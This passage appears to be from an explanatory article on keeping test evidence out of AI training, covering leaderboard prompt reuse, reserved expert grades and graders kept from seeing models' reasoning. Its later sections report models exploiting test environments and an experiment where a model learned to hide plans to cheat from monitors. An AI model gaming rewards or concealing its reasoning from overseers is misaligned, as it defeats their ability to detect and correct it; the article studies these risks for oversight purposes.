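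Some prompts also repeat from one month to the next, so a company that has one month's prompts already has part of the next month's test. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and about 9% appeared again in nearly the same form.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. Both sides agree, though, that the private testing took place, and LMArena defends it by saying that any company may do it if the site has capacity.

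### What it costs to reserve grades

If a developer has paid physicians for 1,000 grades and keeps 200 out of training, the model learns from only 800, but the loss may be small. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness rose by about 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, reserving a fifth of the comparisons lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and reserving half lowers it by about one point. However, the formula describes tens of thousands of comparisons by crowdworkers. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a team with 2,200 expert comparisons can't reserve many.

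The decision is harder when a reserved grade reveals a fault. For example, a physician grading for the final test may find that the chatbot recommends giving water to a three-month-old. The developer can use that grade to stop the release without weakening the test. But the chatbot still needs fixing, and the quickest fix is to train on the case.

If the developer moves every failed case into the training data, the test soon becomes meaningless. Say the reserved set has 500 cases and the model passes 400. Once the 100 failures are moved, the model passes all 400 remaining cases. Adding 100 new cases doesn't fix this, because a model that is still right 80% of the time would pass about 80 of them and score about 480 out of 500, or 96%.

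Dividing the reserve into batches avoids this. With five random batches of 100 cases, the developer tests each release on a new batch and then trains on that whole batch, including both passes and failures. The next batch still gives an unbiased result, but its margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 3.5 for the full set. After five releases, the developer has to pay for more grades.

The developer could instead leave the case in the test and write new training examples about infants and water. This keeps the exact case out of training, but the people who wrote the examples knew what the test contained. If the model then passes, it may have learned to be careful with infants in general, or only about water. A case about honey would help show which it learned, if nobody had thought of honey while writing the examples.

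Test results affect training through the decisions developers make. Singh and colleagues point out that a company can benefit from Arena's data without training on any of it, for example by using the mix of topics to decide how much of each kind of training data to use. A developer who reads 50 failed answers will remember them when planning the next model. To limit this, the people who hold the reserved grades can report only a total score or a pass or fail to the model's trainers, who then know less about what to fix. A hospital might accept that for its final safety check but still want detailed feedback at every earlier stage.

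### Reasoning that graders don't see

Developers can also keep some of a model's writing out of training, such as the reasoning that many current models produce before they answer or act. Monitors can use this reasoning to detect cheating only if training doesn't teach the model to disguise its plans. In an OpenAI experiment, penalizing a model for planning to cheat taught it to hide those plans.

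On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. During training, graders then score only the model's actions and answers, and the reasoning remains available as separate evidence. The drawback is that graders will miss some cheating they would have caught by reading the reasoning.

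The separation had already failed by accident at OpenAI, which disclosed that graders had read the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an outside safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns one accident and doesn't show that graders could routinely read the reasoning without harm.

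Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't completely isolate it from training, since the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and rewarding the answer can change the reasoning. OpenAI therefore has to keep measuring how much monitors can learn from the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce this by much, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now checks it during training and before deployment. If OpenAI rejects models that fail the check, it is using the result as a selection signal, with the effects described above.

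People can also bring evidence that was kept out of training back into it. The September guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. If staff discover an exploit by reading a model's reasoning and then adjust the grader to catch it, the reasoning has influenced training even though no grader read it. Staff will probably think this worthwhile, because otherwise they would keep rewarding a known exploit. But a model that reveals its exploits in its reasoning will lose them sooner than one that doesn't, so some pressure towards concealment remains.

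To check whether a company has kept its reserved evidence separate, an outsider needs access to the training data and the records of how the company used them, because a model's scores don't show this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's agreement in November 2026 to give four outside organisations some of this access. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.
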